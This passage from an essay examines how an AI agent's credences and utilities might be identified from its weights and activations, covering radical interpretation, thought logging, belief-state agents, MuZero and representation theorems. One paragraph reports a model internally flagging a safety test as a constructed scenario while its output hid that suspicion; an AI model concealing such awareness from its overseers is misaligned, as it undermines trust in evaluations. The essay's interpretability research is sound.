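# Finding an artificial agent's credences and utilities in its internal states

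## What it means to find a credence or a utility inside a machine

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, describes an agent with two sets of numbers. The agent's credences measure how likely it takes various things to be, and its utilities measure how much it values various outcomes. Economists and psychologists usually infer both from what people choose and say, since nobody can read either off a brain. But an observer with full access to an artificial agent, such as a game-playing program or a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), can inspect every number it stores or computes. Some of those numbers, alone or in combination, may be its credences and utilities. Finding out which, if any, is partly an engineering problem and partly a philosophical one, because someone first has to say what would make a number inside a machine a credence or a utility.

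The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system may represent a war because it believes one has broken out or because it is trying to start one. Anyone responsible for the system would want to know which of these is true.

### Propositions, credences and utilities

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the earth moves. It differs from a sentence, since Italian and English speakers can express the same proposition in different words. Philosophers call a state that relates an agent to a proposition a "propositional attitude", and belief and desire are the standard examples. Both can have the same proposition as their object, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that they differ in direction of fit. A belief has to match the world and is false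 if it doesn't, whereas a desire is satisfied only when the world matches it.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone with credence 0.25 that it will rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. A utility is a number for how strongly an agent desires something, but it has no natural scale. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, so a utility of 9 has meaning only in relation to the agent's other utilities.

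An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the act will lead to that outcome. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the act open to it with the largest sum.

Consider an agent that looks after a machine and must decide whether to inspect it. The agent has credence 0.2 that the machine is faulty, and so credence 0.8 that it is sound. Compared with skipping the inspection, inspecting gains 9 if the machine is faulty and loses 1 if it is sound. (One can picture an inspection that costs 1 and, where there is a fault, prevents a breakdown that would have cost 10.) The expected gain from inspecting is

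$$0.2 \times 9 + 0.8 \times (-1) = 1.8 - 0.8 = 1.0$$

which is more than zero, so the agent inspects. For any credence *p* that the machine is faulty, the expected gain is 9*p* − (1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 1. The agent would therefore inspect at any credence above 0.1, and it does exactly the same thing at 0.2 as at 0.9.

### Weights and activations

If an engineer wrote this agent by hand, the number 0.2 might be stored in a variable with a helpful name. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which have no such labels. A network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps, and it contains two kinds of number. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network runs. The activations are the intermediate results that the network computes for a particular input, and they change with every input.

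Chalmers connects these with an older distinction about minds. A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. That belief is a standing (or "dispositional") attitude, which can become active but usually isn't. A judgement someone is making now is an active (or "occurrent") attitude. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights encode standing attitudes and its activations encode active ones. On this picture, a trained version of the inspection agent would carry its payoffs in its weights, because the payoffs are the same for every machine. Its credence about the machine in front of it would appear in the activations once the sensor readings came in.

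The match is only rough. Payoffs that a user types into a language model's prompt affect its activations but not its weights. Standing attitudes are also far too numerous for each to have its own place. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France arguably also believes that either Paris is the capital of France or the moon is made of cheese, and endlessly many other claims of this kind. Finding a standing attitude "in the weights" may often mean only finding that the weights reliably produce the active state when it is needed.

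### Three versions of the problem

The philosopher David Lewis gave the general problem its best-known form in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what causes what, but nothing about what he believes, what he desires or what his words mean. The task is to use these facts to "solve for the rest". Lewis let Karl's beliefs and desires come in degrees, so a solution would include Karl's credences and utilities.

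To get from the physical facts to the attitudes, Lewis relied on principles he took to be part of everyone's common-sense understanding of people. Two of them matter most for credences and utilities. His Rationalization Principle requires that, according to the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl, whatever he does has the highest expected utility among the things he could have done. His Principle of Charity requires, roughly, that we ascribe to Karl the beliefs we would have had with his evidence and training, and basic values not too far from ours. Applied to the inspection agent, the first principle rules out any credences and utilities on which skipping the inspection would have had higher expected utility. If the agent's only evidence was a faint rattle, the second rules out a credence of 0.99 that the machine is faulty, unless a rattle would have convinced us too.

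Lewis said that his real interest was in how the physical facts about a person settle the mental ones. He said that his problem was not a "real-life task", and he did not offer it as a method for finding anything out. The problem allows an interpreter to look inside Karl, but Lewis gave no instructions for doing so. The procedure he favoured starts by taking Karl's behaviour and his history of evidence from the physical facts, and fits beliefs and desires to those. No step involves looking for a belief in Karl's brain. Lewis even wanted to keep scientific findings that go beyond common sense out of the principles, "on pain of changing the subject".

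Donald Davidson, whose work Lewis was answering, allowed the interpreter much less. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), he ruled out any detailed prior information about a speaker's beliefs and intentions, so the interpreter must work out what the speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean at the same time. A 1980 essay in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004) adds desire. There the interpreter starts out knowing which sentences a person would prefer to be true and which events cause those preferences, but not what any of the sentences mean. Davidson hoped to recover degrees of belief, utilities and meanings together from the pattern of these preferences. This is difficult because each preference depends on both credence and utility. The inspection agent inspects because of its credence and its payoffs, and a single choice does not show how much each contributed. To make progress,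 Davidson assumed that the whole pattern is more or less rational, though even a perfectly rational pattern of choices can fit more than one combination of credences and utilities.

Davidson also considered machines, and he doubted that access to their workings would help as much as one might expect. Even if a computer does think and we know its program, the program specifies only which symbols follow from which, not what they stand for. An engineer who copied a person molecule by molecule would know everything about the copy's construction but might not know what it thought. To find out, Davidson argued, the engineer would have to interpret the copy's behaviour as we interpret one another's. He also thought that attitudes come only in large numbers, so a chess computer cannot want to win if it has no other desires and no idea of what a game is. Until a system has much of this background,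 he wrote, we may say that it contains representations of information and even of goals, but not that it has the information or goals itself.

This is a good objection to the idea that finding 0.2 in a memory register is enough to find a credence. The register's value relates to faults only because of what sets it and what it affects. But these connections run inside the machine as well as outside it, and an observer who can trace the internal ones has evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacks.

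Chalmers's version of the problem allows that evidence. The task is to work out an AI system's propositional attitudes from the computational facts about it and any relevant facts about its surroundings. For a neural network, the computational facts cover its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, which is much more than the bare program Davidson had in mind. People can work on this problem in practice, unlike Lewis's, which was a thought experiment. Nobody has ever had a full account of a person's brain states, but engineers have a nearly full account of the computations in a network and can run it again under different conditions to see what changes.

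We have no complete theory of which computational states amount to which attitudes. As *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes, philosophers do not even agree on what a belief is. Chalmers sidesteps part of the dispute by widening the notion of an attitude. In a useful sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, though it has no mind. The claim that an artificial agent has credences and utilities in this wider sense is about how the agent works, and it leaves open whether the agent is conscious.

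### Thought logging

Chalmers gives the name "thought logging" to what a full solution would deliver. A thought-logging system would take the computational facts about an AI system as its input and produce a running list of that system's attitudes. His miniature example is a chess program. Its log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with credence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. An entry for the inspection agent might look like this:

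An agent has credence 0.2 that a machine is faulty. Relative to skipping the inspection, it assigns a utility of +9 to inspecting a faulty machine and −1 to inspecting a sound one. It therefore inspects the machine.

A complete log is impossible if an agent has infinitely many standing attitudes, so Chalmers suggests recording only the active ones, or letting the user search for those that matter. A richer log would also show which attitudes led to which others, and which mechanisms inside the network were responsible. He expects the work to take decades.

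Some recent tools produce text that looks like a thought log. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). One copy of a language model learns to turn an activation into a short passage of English, and another copy learns to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the passage scores. During a safety test, one passage included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model's output had expressed no such suspicion.

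Anthropic warns that these passages can be wrong, and an independent test suggests that the scoring does little to prevent it. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* describes two versions of the tool trained on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from sensible descriptions of text and the other from deliberately false ones. The first captured 70% of the variation in the activations and the second 68%, but only 7.6% of the first version's claims fit the text that the model was reading, and less than 1% of the second's did. Anthropic's version for a much larger model was more accurate: 64% of its claims about a text's general theme held up, but only 24% of its claims about details. Even an accurate passage would fall short of a log entry. "This feels like a constructed scenario" is phrased as a belief but gives no degree, and the phrasing may come from the copy of the model that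 wrote the passage.

### Why an active concept is not yet an attitude

Researchers can often show that a concept is active in a network at a given moment. To find a credence or a utility, they must also establish which proposition the active concepts form and what attitude the system takes toward it. Chalmers illustrates the need for the first step with the concepts *kill* and *humans*, which are both active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The second step is needed because the system may believe the proposition, want it to be true, give it a middling probability, or merely suppose it to work out what would follow.

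Supposition is a particular problem when looking for credences, because calculating expected utility requires it. To arrive at 1.8, the inspection agent has to consider what inspecting would gain if the machine were faulty. An agent that calculates this way will represent a faulty machine whether its credence in a fault is 0.2 or 0.02, so a detector for the concept *fault* would go off in both cases. The 1.8 doesn't isolate the credence either, since it would also rise with the payoff.

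Experiments provide evidence that networks reuse the same content under different attitudes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) gave language models short stories in which a character has a belief about an object's colour, and the models had to complete a sentence with a colour. Altering activations inside the models showed that they use a single slot for both the colour the character believes the object has and its real colour. The network keeps belief and reality separate by how it routes information over that slot. The result concerns beliefs that a model attributes to characters, so it does not reveal the model's own attitudes. But an observer who found "red" in the slot and looked no further could not tell whether the object was red or a character merely thought so.

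Language models also play characters themselves, so pretence is another possibility. A model in character may assert a proposition fluently and repeatedly, but its assertions alone do not show whether it represents the proposition as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studies this with probes, which are small models trained to predict some quantity (here, whether a statement is true) from another model's activations.

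### Where, whether and what else

An observer who says that the inspection agent has credence 0.2 in a fault therefore has three questions to answer.

The agent should contain something, whether a single stored number or a pattern across thousands of activations, from which the observer can recover 0.2 for this machine and the right values for other machines.

A network may carry information that does not affect its behavior. The natural way to test whether an agent uses a state is to change the state and see whether the agent acts differently. If the observer lowers the credence from 0.2 to 0.05, the expected gain from inspecting falls from 1.0 to −0.5, and an agent that relies on that state should skip the inspection. The change must be large enough to make inspecting no longer worthwhile. Lowering the credence to 0.15 leaves an expected gain of 0.5, so the agent would go on inspecting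 even if it relied on the state completely.

Observing the agent's behaviour can give us the same credence only if we also know its utilities. Someone who knows the payoffs and sees the agent inspect once learns only that its credence is above 0.1. Someone who can raise the cost of an inspection, and finds that the agent stops inspecting when the cost passes 2, can infer the credence of 0.2 without opening the agent, provided that the agent does treat a breakdown as a loss of 10. If it treats a breakdown as a loss of only 5, the same choices imply a credence of 0.4. An independent reading of the agent's internal states could decide between the two. It could also give a number that fits neither, and the observer would then have to work out whether the reading was wrong or the agent was not maximising expected utility.

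## Agents built with explicit probabilities and payoffs

Credences and utilities should be easiest to find in an agent whose designer put them there. The usual design for such an agent is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of an agent acting in a world it cannot fully see. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate it with a robot that has a map of an office building but moves and senses unreliably. The robot sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a corridor for a corner, so it might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, while allowing some chance that it is on the fifth.

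The robot's program has two parts. A state estimator maintains a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the world could be in, and a policy uses that belief state to choose an action. The program has to track how unsure it is, even though storing only the most likely location would be simpler, because a lost robot may do better to look for a landmark than to set off for its destination. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the numbers in the belief state as the agent's "subjective probability", which makes them credences.

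### Updating a belief and choosing an act

The designer supplies two sets of probabilities. *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that the world moves from state *s* to state *s′* when the agent takes action *a*, and *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) is the probability that the agent then observes *o*. If *b* is the old belief state, the new credence in *s′* is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

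The sum carries the old belief forward by adding up the probabilities of all the ways the world could have arrived at *s′*. Multiplying by *O* then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. The denominator is the same for every *s′* and only makes the new credences add up to 1.

Suppose that yesterday the inspection agent had credence 0.04 that its machine was faulty. The expected gain from inspecting was −0.6, so it skipped the inspection. Overnight, a sound machine has a 1 in 16 chance (0.0625) of developing a fault, and a faulty machine stays faulty. Before today's sensor reading, the credence in a fault is therefore

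$$0.04 \times 1 + 0.96 \times 0.0625 = 0.10$$

which is exactly where inspecting and skipping are equally good. Then the sensor picks up a rattle. Faulty machines rattle on 90% of mornings and sound ones on 40%, so the new credence is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.10}{0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.09}{0.45} = 0.2$$

and the agent inspects. If the sensor had been silent, the credence would have dropped to about 0.02 and the agent would have skipped the inspection again.

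The choice itself needs a payoff table, *R*(*s*, *a*), which lists what each action earns in each state. An agent that looks only one step ahead picks the action with the largest sum of *b*(*s*)*R*(*s*, *a*) over all states. An agent that plans further ahead picks the action that maximises

$$\sum_{s} b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a,b)\,V(b'_{a,o})$$

Here *V* is the highest total reward the agent can expect from the belief state it would hold after taking action *a* and observing *o*. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The second sum can make it worthwhile to stop and read a sign. The inspection agent treats each day separately, so it needs only the first sum.

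An observer can point to this agent's credence, the entry for *faulty* in *b*, and its utilities, the entries in *R*.

The agent's credence can be wrong. Suppose the designer misjudged the sensor, and machines without a fault actually rattle on 70% of mornings. Someone who knew this would put the chance of a fault at 0.125, but the agent would still compute 0.2 and act on it. An observer searching the agent's memory for its credence would therefore need to look for 0.2.

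### Reward, value and utility

The payoff table is easy to confuse with two other things. A reward is a score that a designer or a training process gives an agent, and a value is an estimate of the total reward still to come from a situation. Neither has to match the agent's own utilities. In the inspection agent, the rewards in the table also serve as utilities, because the agent consults the table whenever it chooses. Many trained agents contain no such table. In Q-learning, a common training method, the rewards shape the network during training, and the finished network outputs a "Q-value" for each action, which estimates the total reward that will follow from taking it. The agent then usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. (Whether such an agent has goals of its own is a question for "Goals and plans in agents trained to act".)

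A Q-value looks like a utility, since it is a number attached to an option and the agent prefers larger ones. But it already has probabilities mixed into it:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

where *r*(*s′*) is the reward for reaching *s′*. The inspection agent's figure of 1.0 for inspecting is a value of this kind. A credence of 0.2 with payoffs of 9 and −1 produces it, and so does a credence of 0.5 with payoffs of 3 and −1. If the figure later rises to 2.0, the agent may have become more confident that there is a fault (0.3 instead of 0.2), or the payoff for catching one may have gone up from 9 to 14.

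The same problem arises for an agent's probabilities about the outcomes of its actions. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, give the example of a maze with a reward at one square. The value of any other square depends only on how many steps it is from the reward. Two squares equally far from the reward have the same value, so agents with different beliefs about which of the two a move leads to could have identical Q-values.

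If the rewards are known, however, an observer can sometimes calculate the agent's credence from its value. If the value is 1.0 and the payoffs are 9 and −1, then 9*p* − (1 − *p*) = 1, so *p* = 0.2. An agent that distinguished three conditions, such as sound, loose and cracked, would have two independent credences, and one equation would not be enough to determine both. Its value under a second payoff table would supply another equation.

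Letcher and colleagues apply this idea to agents that learn to pursue many goals, each with its own reward function. Their method, P-learning, starts with a guess at the transition probabilities and adjusts it until it agrees with all the agent's Q-values. They prove that one goal is usually enough if the environment has finitely many states and no randomness. In random environments, their guarantee holds only if there are at least as many goals as states. In FourRooms, a small grid world, they recovered the probabilities almost perfectly from 1 goal in the version without randomness, 4 goals in a windy version and 20 in a version with random teleporting. They also trained an agent to move a simulated arm to particular positions, extracted a model from it, and trained a new controller entirely inside that model. The controller was nearly optimal at reaching target speeds, a task the original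 agent had never practised.

This is good evidence that Q-values for many goals can together determine a model of the world. But the method needs the reward functions as an input, so it cannot discover both an agent's utilities and its probabilities. The observer also calculates the probabilities that would make the Q-values consistent, rather than finding them stored in the agent. Letcher and colleagues describe a model that fits as only "one possible" belief of the agent.

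### MuZero's hidden states

A designer can also give an agent something called a state, and a function that predicts the next one, without giving it a belief state. MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, works this way. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) report in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that MuZero matched the superhuman play of an earlier program, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had from the start.

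MuZero has three connected networks. One turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and an expected reward. The last takes a hidden state and produces a policy (a probability for each move) and a value. To choose a move, MuZero chains these together in a search that runs 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Training unrolls the model for *K* steps and minimises

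$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \bigl[\,\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\,\bigr] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The three terms in brackets measure errors in the predicted reward, value and policy, and the last term discourages large weights. No term rewards the model for representing the board correctly. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". The original version also predicts a single next state for each move, rather than a probability distribution over possible states.

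An agent can plan well on this basis because planning needs only the right values. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model that predicts a single next state can get one-step values right even when the world is random. It also proves that if the model includes chance, MuZero's training method favours models with less randomness than the world has.

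The inspection agent shows why. Among machines like the one in front of it, inspecting is worth 9 in a fifth of cases and −1 in the rest. A model that samples outcomes with exactly these probabilities will often predict 9 when the result is −1, or the reverse, and its average squared error is 32. A model that always predicts an imaginary state worth 1.0 has an average squared error of 16. Training to reduce this error would therefore lead the model to predict a state that no machine is ever in, and the prediction would no longer contain the probability 0.2.

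What MuZero learns varies with the game. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained it on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They found that the hidden states largely reproduced the grid of possible positions and speeds, although the training didn't require this. But the grid was warped, so that some situations with similar positions and speeds but very different values lay far apart. The hidden states that MuZero computed from real observations also lay in a different region from those it predicted for the same sequence of moves. A probe that could read the car's position from the observation-based states might therefore fail on the predicted ones, which the search uses.

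*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examined MuZero's search by training decoders to turn its hidden states back into pictures of the game. The pictures were mostly accurate for Go and Gomoku (five in a row), but in three Atari video games they deteriorated badly beyond about five steps ahead, which was as far as MuZero's training had gone. In Gomoku, the search included impossible positions, such as some in which White completed a row of five after Black had already won. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry, but MuZero's estimate of who would win stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. These results may not carry over to ordinary MuZero, because the decoders were trained together with the rest of the system, which encouraged the hidden states to keep information about the board.

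Even MuZero's predicted values are reliable only in some cases. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports that the predictions were accurate a step or two ahead, got worse further out, and were worst for moves that the agent was unlikely to make. MuZero normally uses its policy to steer the search towards promising moves. When He and colleagues removed that guidance, the search through the learned model failed completely in the games Lunar Lander and Breakout. The same search with a perfect model of the game did not fail in this way. A utility calculation needs to cover acts that the agent will reject as well as those it will take, and MuZero's learned model is least reliable for the rejected ones.

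*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a favourable case, in which a system changes according to linear equations with Gaussian noise and its costs eventually depend on every part of the hidden state. The correct belief about that state is a Gaussian whose width settles to a fixed value, so an agent only has to track its centre. The paper proves that a learner that only predicts future costs, much as MuZero predicts rewards, will nearly recover that centre up to a rotation. The learner's internal state therefore contains the right information, but no single number in it has to represent, say, position.

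Training a model to predict the world instead of the payoff tends to make its states easier to read. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined two systems, IRIS and DIAMOND, that learn to simulate Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read object positions from both, and shifting the hidden states along the probes' directions changed the simulated games accordingly. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) concludes that states learned for forecasting and states learned for deciding need different tests. For example, MuZero's states may contain everything it needs to play even if the screen can't be reconstructed from them.

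### Preferences written as probabilities

Active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, allows a different confusion, between preferences and beliefs. The designer gives the agent a probability distribution over the outcomes it is to bring about, known as a prior belief, instead of a separate table of rewards. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) show in *What is value* that any policy that maximises reward can be rewritten in this form. They used the method to solve the MountainCar problem without a reward function.

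In the version of the theory in Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The anatomy of choice*, the agent favours acts whose likely outcomes, *Q*(*o*), come closest to the preferred distribution, *P*(*o*). The measure of distance is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it splits into two parts:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, P) = \sum_{o} Q(o)\ln P(o) \;-\; \sum_{o} Q(o)\ln Q(o)$$

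The first part is an expected utility if the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its preferred probability, *U*(*o*) = ln *P*(*o*). Raising *e* to the power of each utility and dividing by the sum of the results converts utilities back to preferred probabilities that add up to 1. The second part is the entropy of the outcomes, which is larger when the outcome is harder to predict.

Suppose that an active inference agent looks after the machine and that its preferred distribution gives 0.9 to *running* and 0.1 to *broken down*. These numbers encode utilities of ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30, so the agent values a running machine 2.2 units above a broken one. Its credence that a particular act will lead to a breakdown is a separate number, in *Q*. Someone who found the 0.1 under the label "prior belief" might mistake it for a credence and report that the agent thinks a breakdown has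 a one in ten chance.

Even after this conversion, the agent maximises the sum of expected utility and an entropy term, not expected utility alone. Suppose one act guarantees a running machine and another carries a 0.2 chance of a breakdown. The safe act has the higher expected utility, −0.11 against −0.54. But the entropy term adds 0.50 to the risky act and nothing to the safe one, which brings the risky act's total to −0.04, so the agent favours it. If the designer doubles both utilities and converts them back, the preferred probability of a breakdown falls from 0.1 to about 0.012, and the agent favours the safe act. Doubling every utility would not affect an ordinary expected utility maximiser, but it can change this agent's choice because the entropy term does not grow with the utilities.

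### What a label settles

A label in the code shows what the designer meant a number to be. In a hand-coded program, an observer can start at the label and read the surrounding lines to see which formula sets the number and which later steps use it. This is nearly enough to identify the inspection agent's credences and utilities, but the observer still has to check that the running program does what the code appears to do. For example, a variable called `belief` might only feed a display on the operator's screen, while the agent's choice depends directly on the sensor.

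The gap is wider when a network computes the labelled number. In *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference*, Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2025) built networks that output a belief state for problems such as railway maintenance, where an exact update may be too slow or the probabilities may be unknown. They tested the networks on problems including a small one for which they could calculate the correct beliefs. Comparing the output with the correct beliefs shows whether it behaves like a good credence, but not whether a decision system that receives the output relies on it.

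An observer who can rerun an agent can also vary its evidence and its payoffs separately. In the inspection agent, with everything else held fixed, the numbers respond as follows:

| Number in the agent | New sensor reading | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in a fault | Changes | Stays the same |
| Payoff for inspecting a faulty machine | Stays the same | Changes |
| Value of inspecting | Changes | Changes |

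A number labelled "utility" that changes with every sensor reading is probably a value. The test is less decisive for credences, because some agents' preferences influence their beliefs. Friston and colleagues found that their active inference agents have an "optimism bias", in which beliefs about ambiguous situations lean towards whatever would suit the agent's preferred plan. In such an agent, a number can change when only the preferences change and still be a credence.

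## What choices alone settle and what they leave open

Economists and philosophers have worked out in detail how much an agent's choices reveal about its credences and utilities. Their main results are representation theorems, which start from the agent's preferences, meaning facts about which options it would choose over which others. These theorems show that if the preferences meet certain conditions, there is a set of credences and utilities on which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. If there were only one such set, an observer could work out the agent's credences and utilities from its choices, without examining its internal states.

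### Measuring with bets

The method goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who sketched it in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that lotteries can measure the distances between utilities. The inspection agent has three possible outcomes: its machine runs undisturbed, it pays 1 for an inspection, or it loses 10 in a breakdown. An observer offers the agent a choice between paying for an inspection and entering a lottery that has a known chance of a breakdown and otherwise leaves the machine undisturbed. The agent is indifferent when the chance of a breakdown is 0.1. On a scale from 0 for a breakdown to 1 for an undisturbed machine, paying for an inspection is therefore worth 0.9.

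Bets can then measure credences. The observer lets the agent choose between a bet that pays a prize if the machine is faulty and one that pays the same prize if a spinning wheel stops on red. If the agent is indifferent when red covers a fifth of the wheel, its credence in a fault is 0.2.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive credences and utilities from preferences without relying on known chances. The preferences are among acts, and an act can be any assignment of outcomes to the possible states of the world. On his definition, an agent considers a fault more likely than rain if it would rather bet on a fault than on rain for the same good prize. Savage required the agent to rank every pair of acts, without cycles, and to ignore any state in which the two acts have the same outcome. The size of the prize must not affect which event the agent prefers to bet on. The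 states must also divide very finely, as they would with a long series of coin tosses, so that comparisons between events can determine exact credences. Savage proved that we can represent an agent that meets all these conditions as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of credences, and with utilities that are fixed apart from their zero and unit.

### An outcome's worth in different states

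Baccelli (2021) writes in *Expected Utility in 3D* that the theorem's uniqueness claim is correct but "significantly incomplete". The credences are unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state.

Without that assumption, the inspection agent has a rival interpretation. On this interpretation its credence in a fault is 0.4, it gains only 4.5 by inspecting a faulty machine, and it loses about 1.33 by inspecting a sound one. The expected gain from inspecting is

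$$0.4 \times 4.5 - 0.6 \times 1.33 = 1.8 - 0.8 = 1.0$$

which is the same as before, because the two products are the same.

More evidence doesn't help the observer. Suppose the agent takes another sensor reading the same morning. Faulty machines still rattle 90% of the time and sound ones 40%.

| | Original interpretation | Rival interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in a fault now | 0.2 | 0.4 |
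| Expected gain from inspecting now | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Credence after another rattle | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Expected gain after another rattle | 2.6 | 2.17 |
| Credence after silence | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Expected gain after silence | −0.6 | −0.75 |

On both interpretations, the agent inspects after a rattle and skips after silence. The interpretations must agree on these choices because both start from the same two numbers, 1.8 and 0.8. To find the gain from inspecting after a reading, the agent multiplies 1.8 by the probability of that reading given a fault, then subtracts 0.8 times its probability given no fault. It divides the result by a positive number so that its credences add up to 1. That number differs between the interpretations, so the gains differ in size, but dividing by it can't turn a gain into a loss.

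The general rule is to multiply the probability of each state by any positive factor, provided that the new probabilities add up to 1, and to divide all the utilities in that state by the same factor. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld pressed this point in a series of papers. In Baccelli's version, if *p* is the old probability function, *q* the new one and *u* the utility function, then

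$$\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s)) = \sum_{s} q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s))\right]$$

for every act *f*. The rival interpretation doubles the probability of a fault and halves the utilities in that state. It also multiplies the probability of a sound machine by three quarters and the utilities there by four thirds.

The rescaling has to apply to every outcome in a state. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in a fault and treats a breakdown as a loss of only 5, but still treats an inspection as a loss of 1 in either state. It would make the same choice today as the original agent. Their choices would differ after a sensor reading that is 0.4 times as likely from a faulty machine as from a sound one. The partly rescaled agent would then have credence 0.21 in a fault and would inspect, whereas the original agent would have credence 0.09 and would not. A fully rescaled agent would also not inspect,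 because it treats an inspection as a loss of 0.5 when the machine is faulty and 1.33 when it is sound.

That may seem a strange way to value money, but it is compatible with state neutrality, one of Savage's conditions. State neutrality only requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and halving every utility in one state doesn't change the order there. Baccelli argues that no stricter condition of the same kind would rule it out either, because such conditions only constrain preferences between acts, and the two interpretations imply the same preferences between acts.

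A natural response is to describe outcomes so fully that the state makes no further difference to their value. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome should be "drinking lemonade in hot weather". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Savage's agent must rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that delivers lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. Similarly, the inspection agent would have to rank an act that catches a fault in a sound machine. Its ordinary choices never involve such an act, so in making them it never compares the same fully described outcome in both states.

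The ambiguity affects credences much more than utilities. Within any state the agent treats as possible, its choices fix the ranking of outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but almost any credences fit those choices. An observer could assign every agent that meets Savage's conditions equal credence in each of the possible states and attribute all differences between agents to their utilities. The observer would then assign the inspection agent a credence of 0.5, a gain of 3.6 and a loss of 1.6.

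Choices alone cannot establish even that an agent has a credence of zero. If the agent's choices ignore the possibility that the factory will flood, it may be certain that there will be no flood, or it may think a flood quite likely but not care what happens to the machine if there is one. Baccelli shows that no choice between acts could distinguish these two cases.

### Preferences between propositions

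The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided impossible acts by letting agents have preferences directly between propositions, including propositions about what they themselves will do. In his theory, the utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true:

$$V(A) = \sum_{i} P(A_i \mid A)\,V(A_i)$$

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding representation theorem. One of its main conditions, averaging, requires "*A* or *B*" to fall between *A* and *B* in the agent's ranking when the two can't both be true. Another, impartiality, supports a test of whether two equally good propositions, *A* and *B*, are equally probable. An observer checks whether the agent ranks "*A* or *C*" and "*B* or *C*" equally, where *C* is better or worse than both. Impartiality requires the answer to be the same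 for every such *C*.

*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* argues that this framework suits an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, because the agent can have credences about itself and needn't rank things it considers impossible. But the choices of such an agent reveal even less. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the full range of alternatives. If *P* and *V* fit the agent's preferences, so do

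$$P' = P\,(cV + d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad V' = \frac{aV + b}{cV + d}$$

for any numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that meet three conditions:

- *ad* − *bc* > 0, which keeps better propositions above worse ones.
- *cV*(*T*) + *d* = 1, where *T* is a proposition that is bound to be true. This makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
- *cV*(*A*) + *d* > 0 for every proposition *A* that the agent considers possible, which keeps the new probabilities positive.

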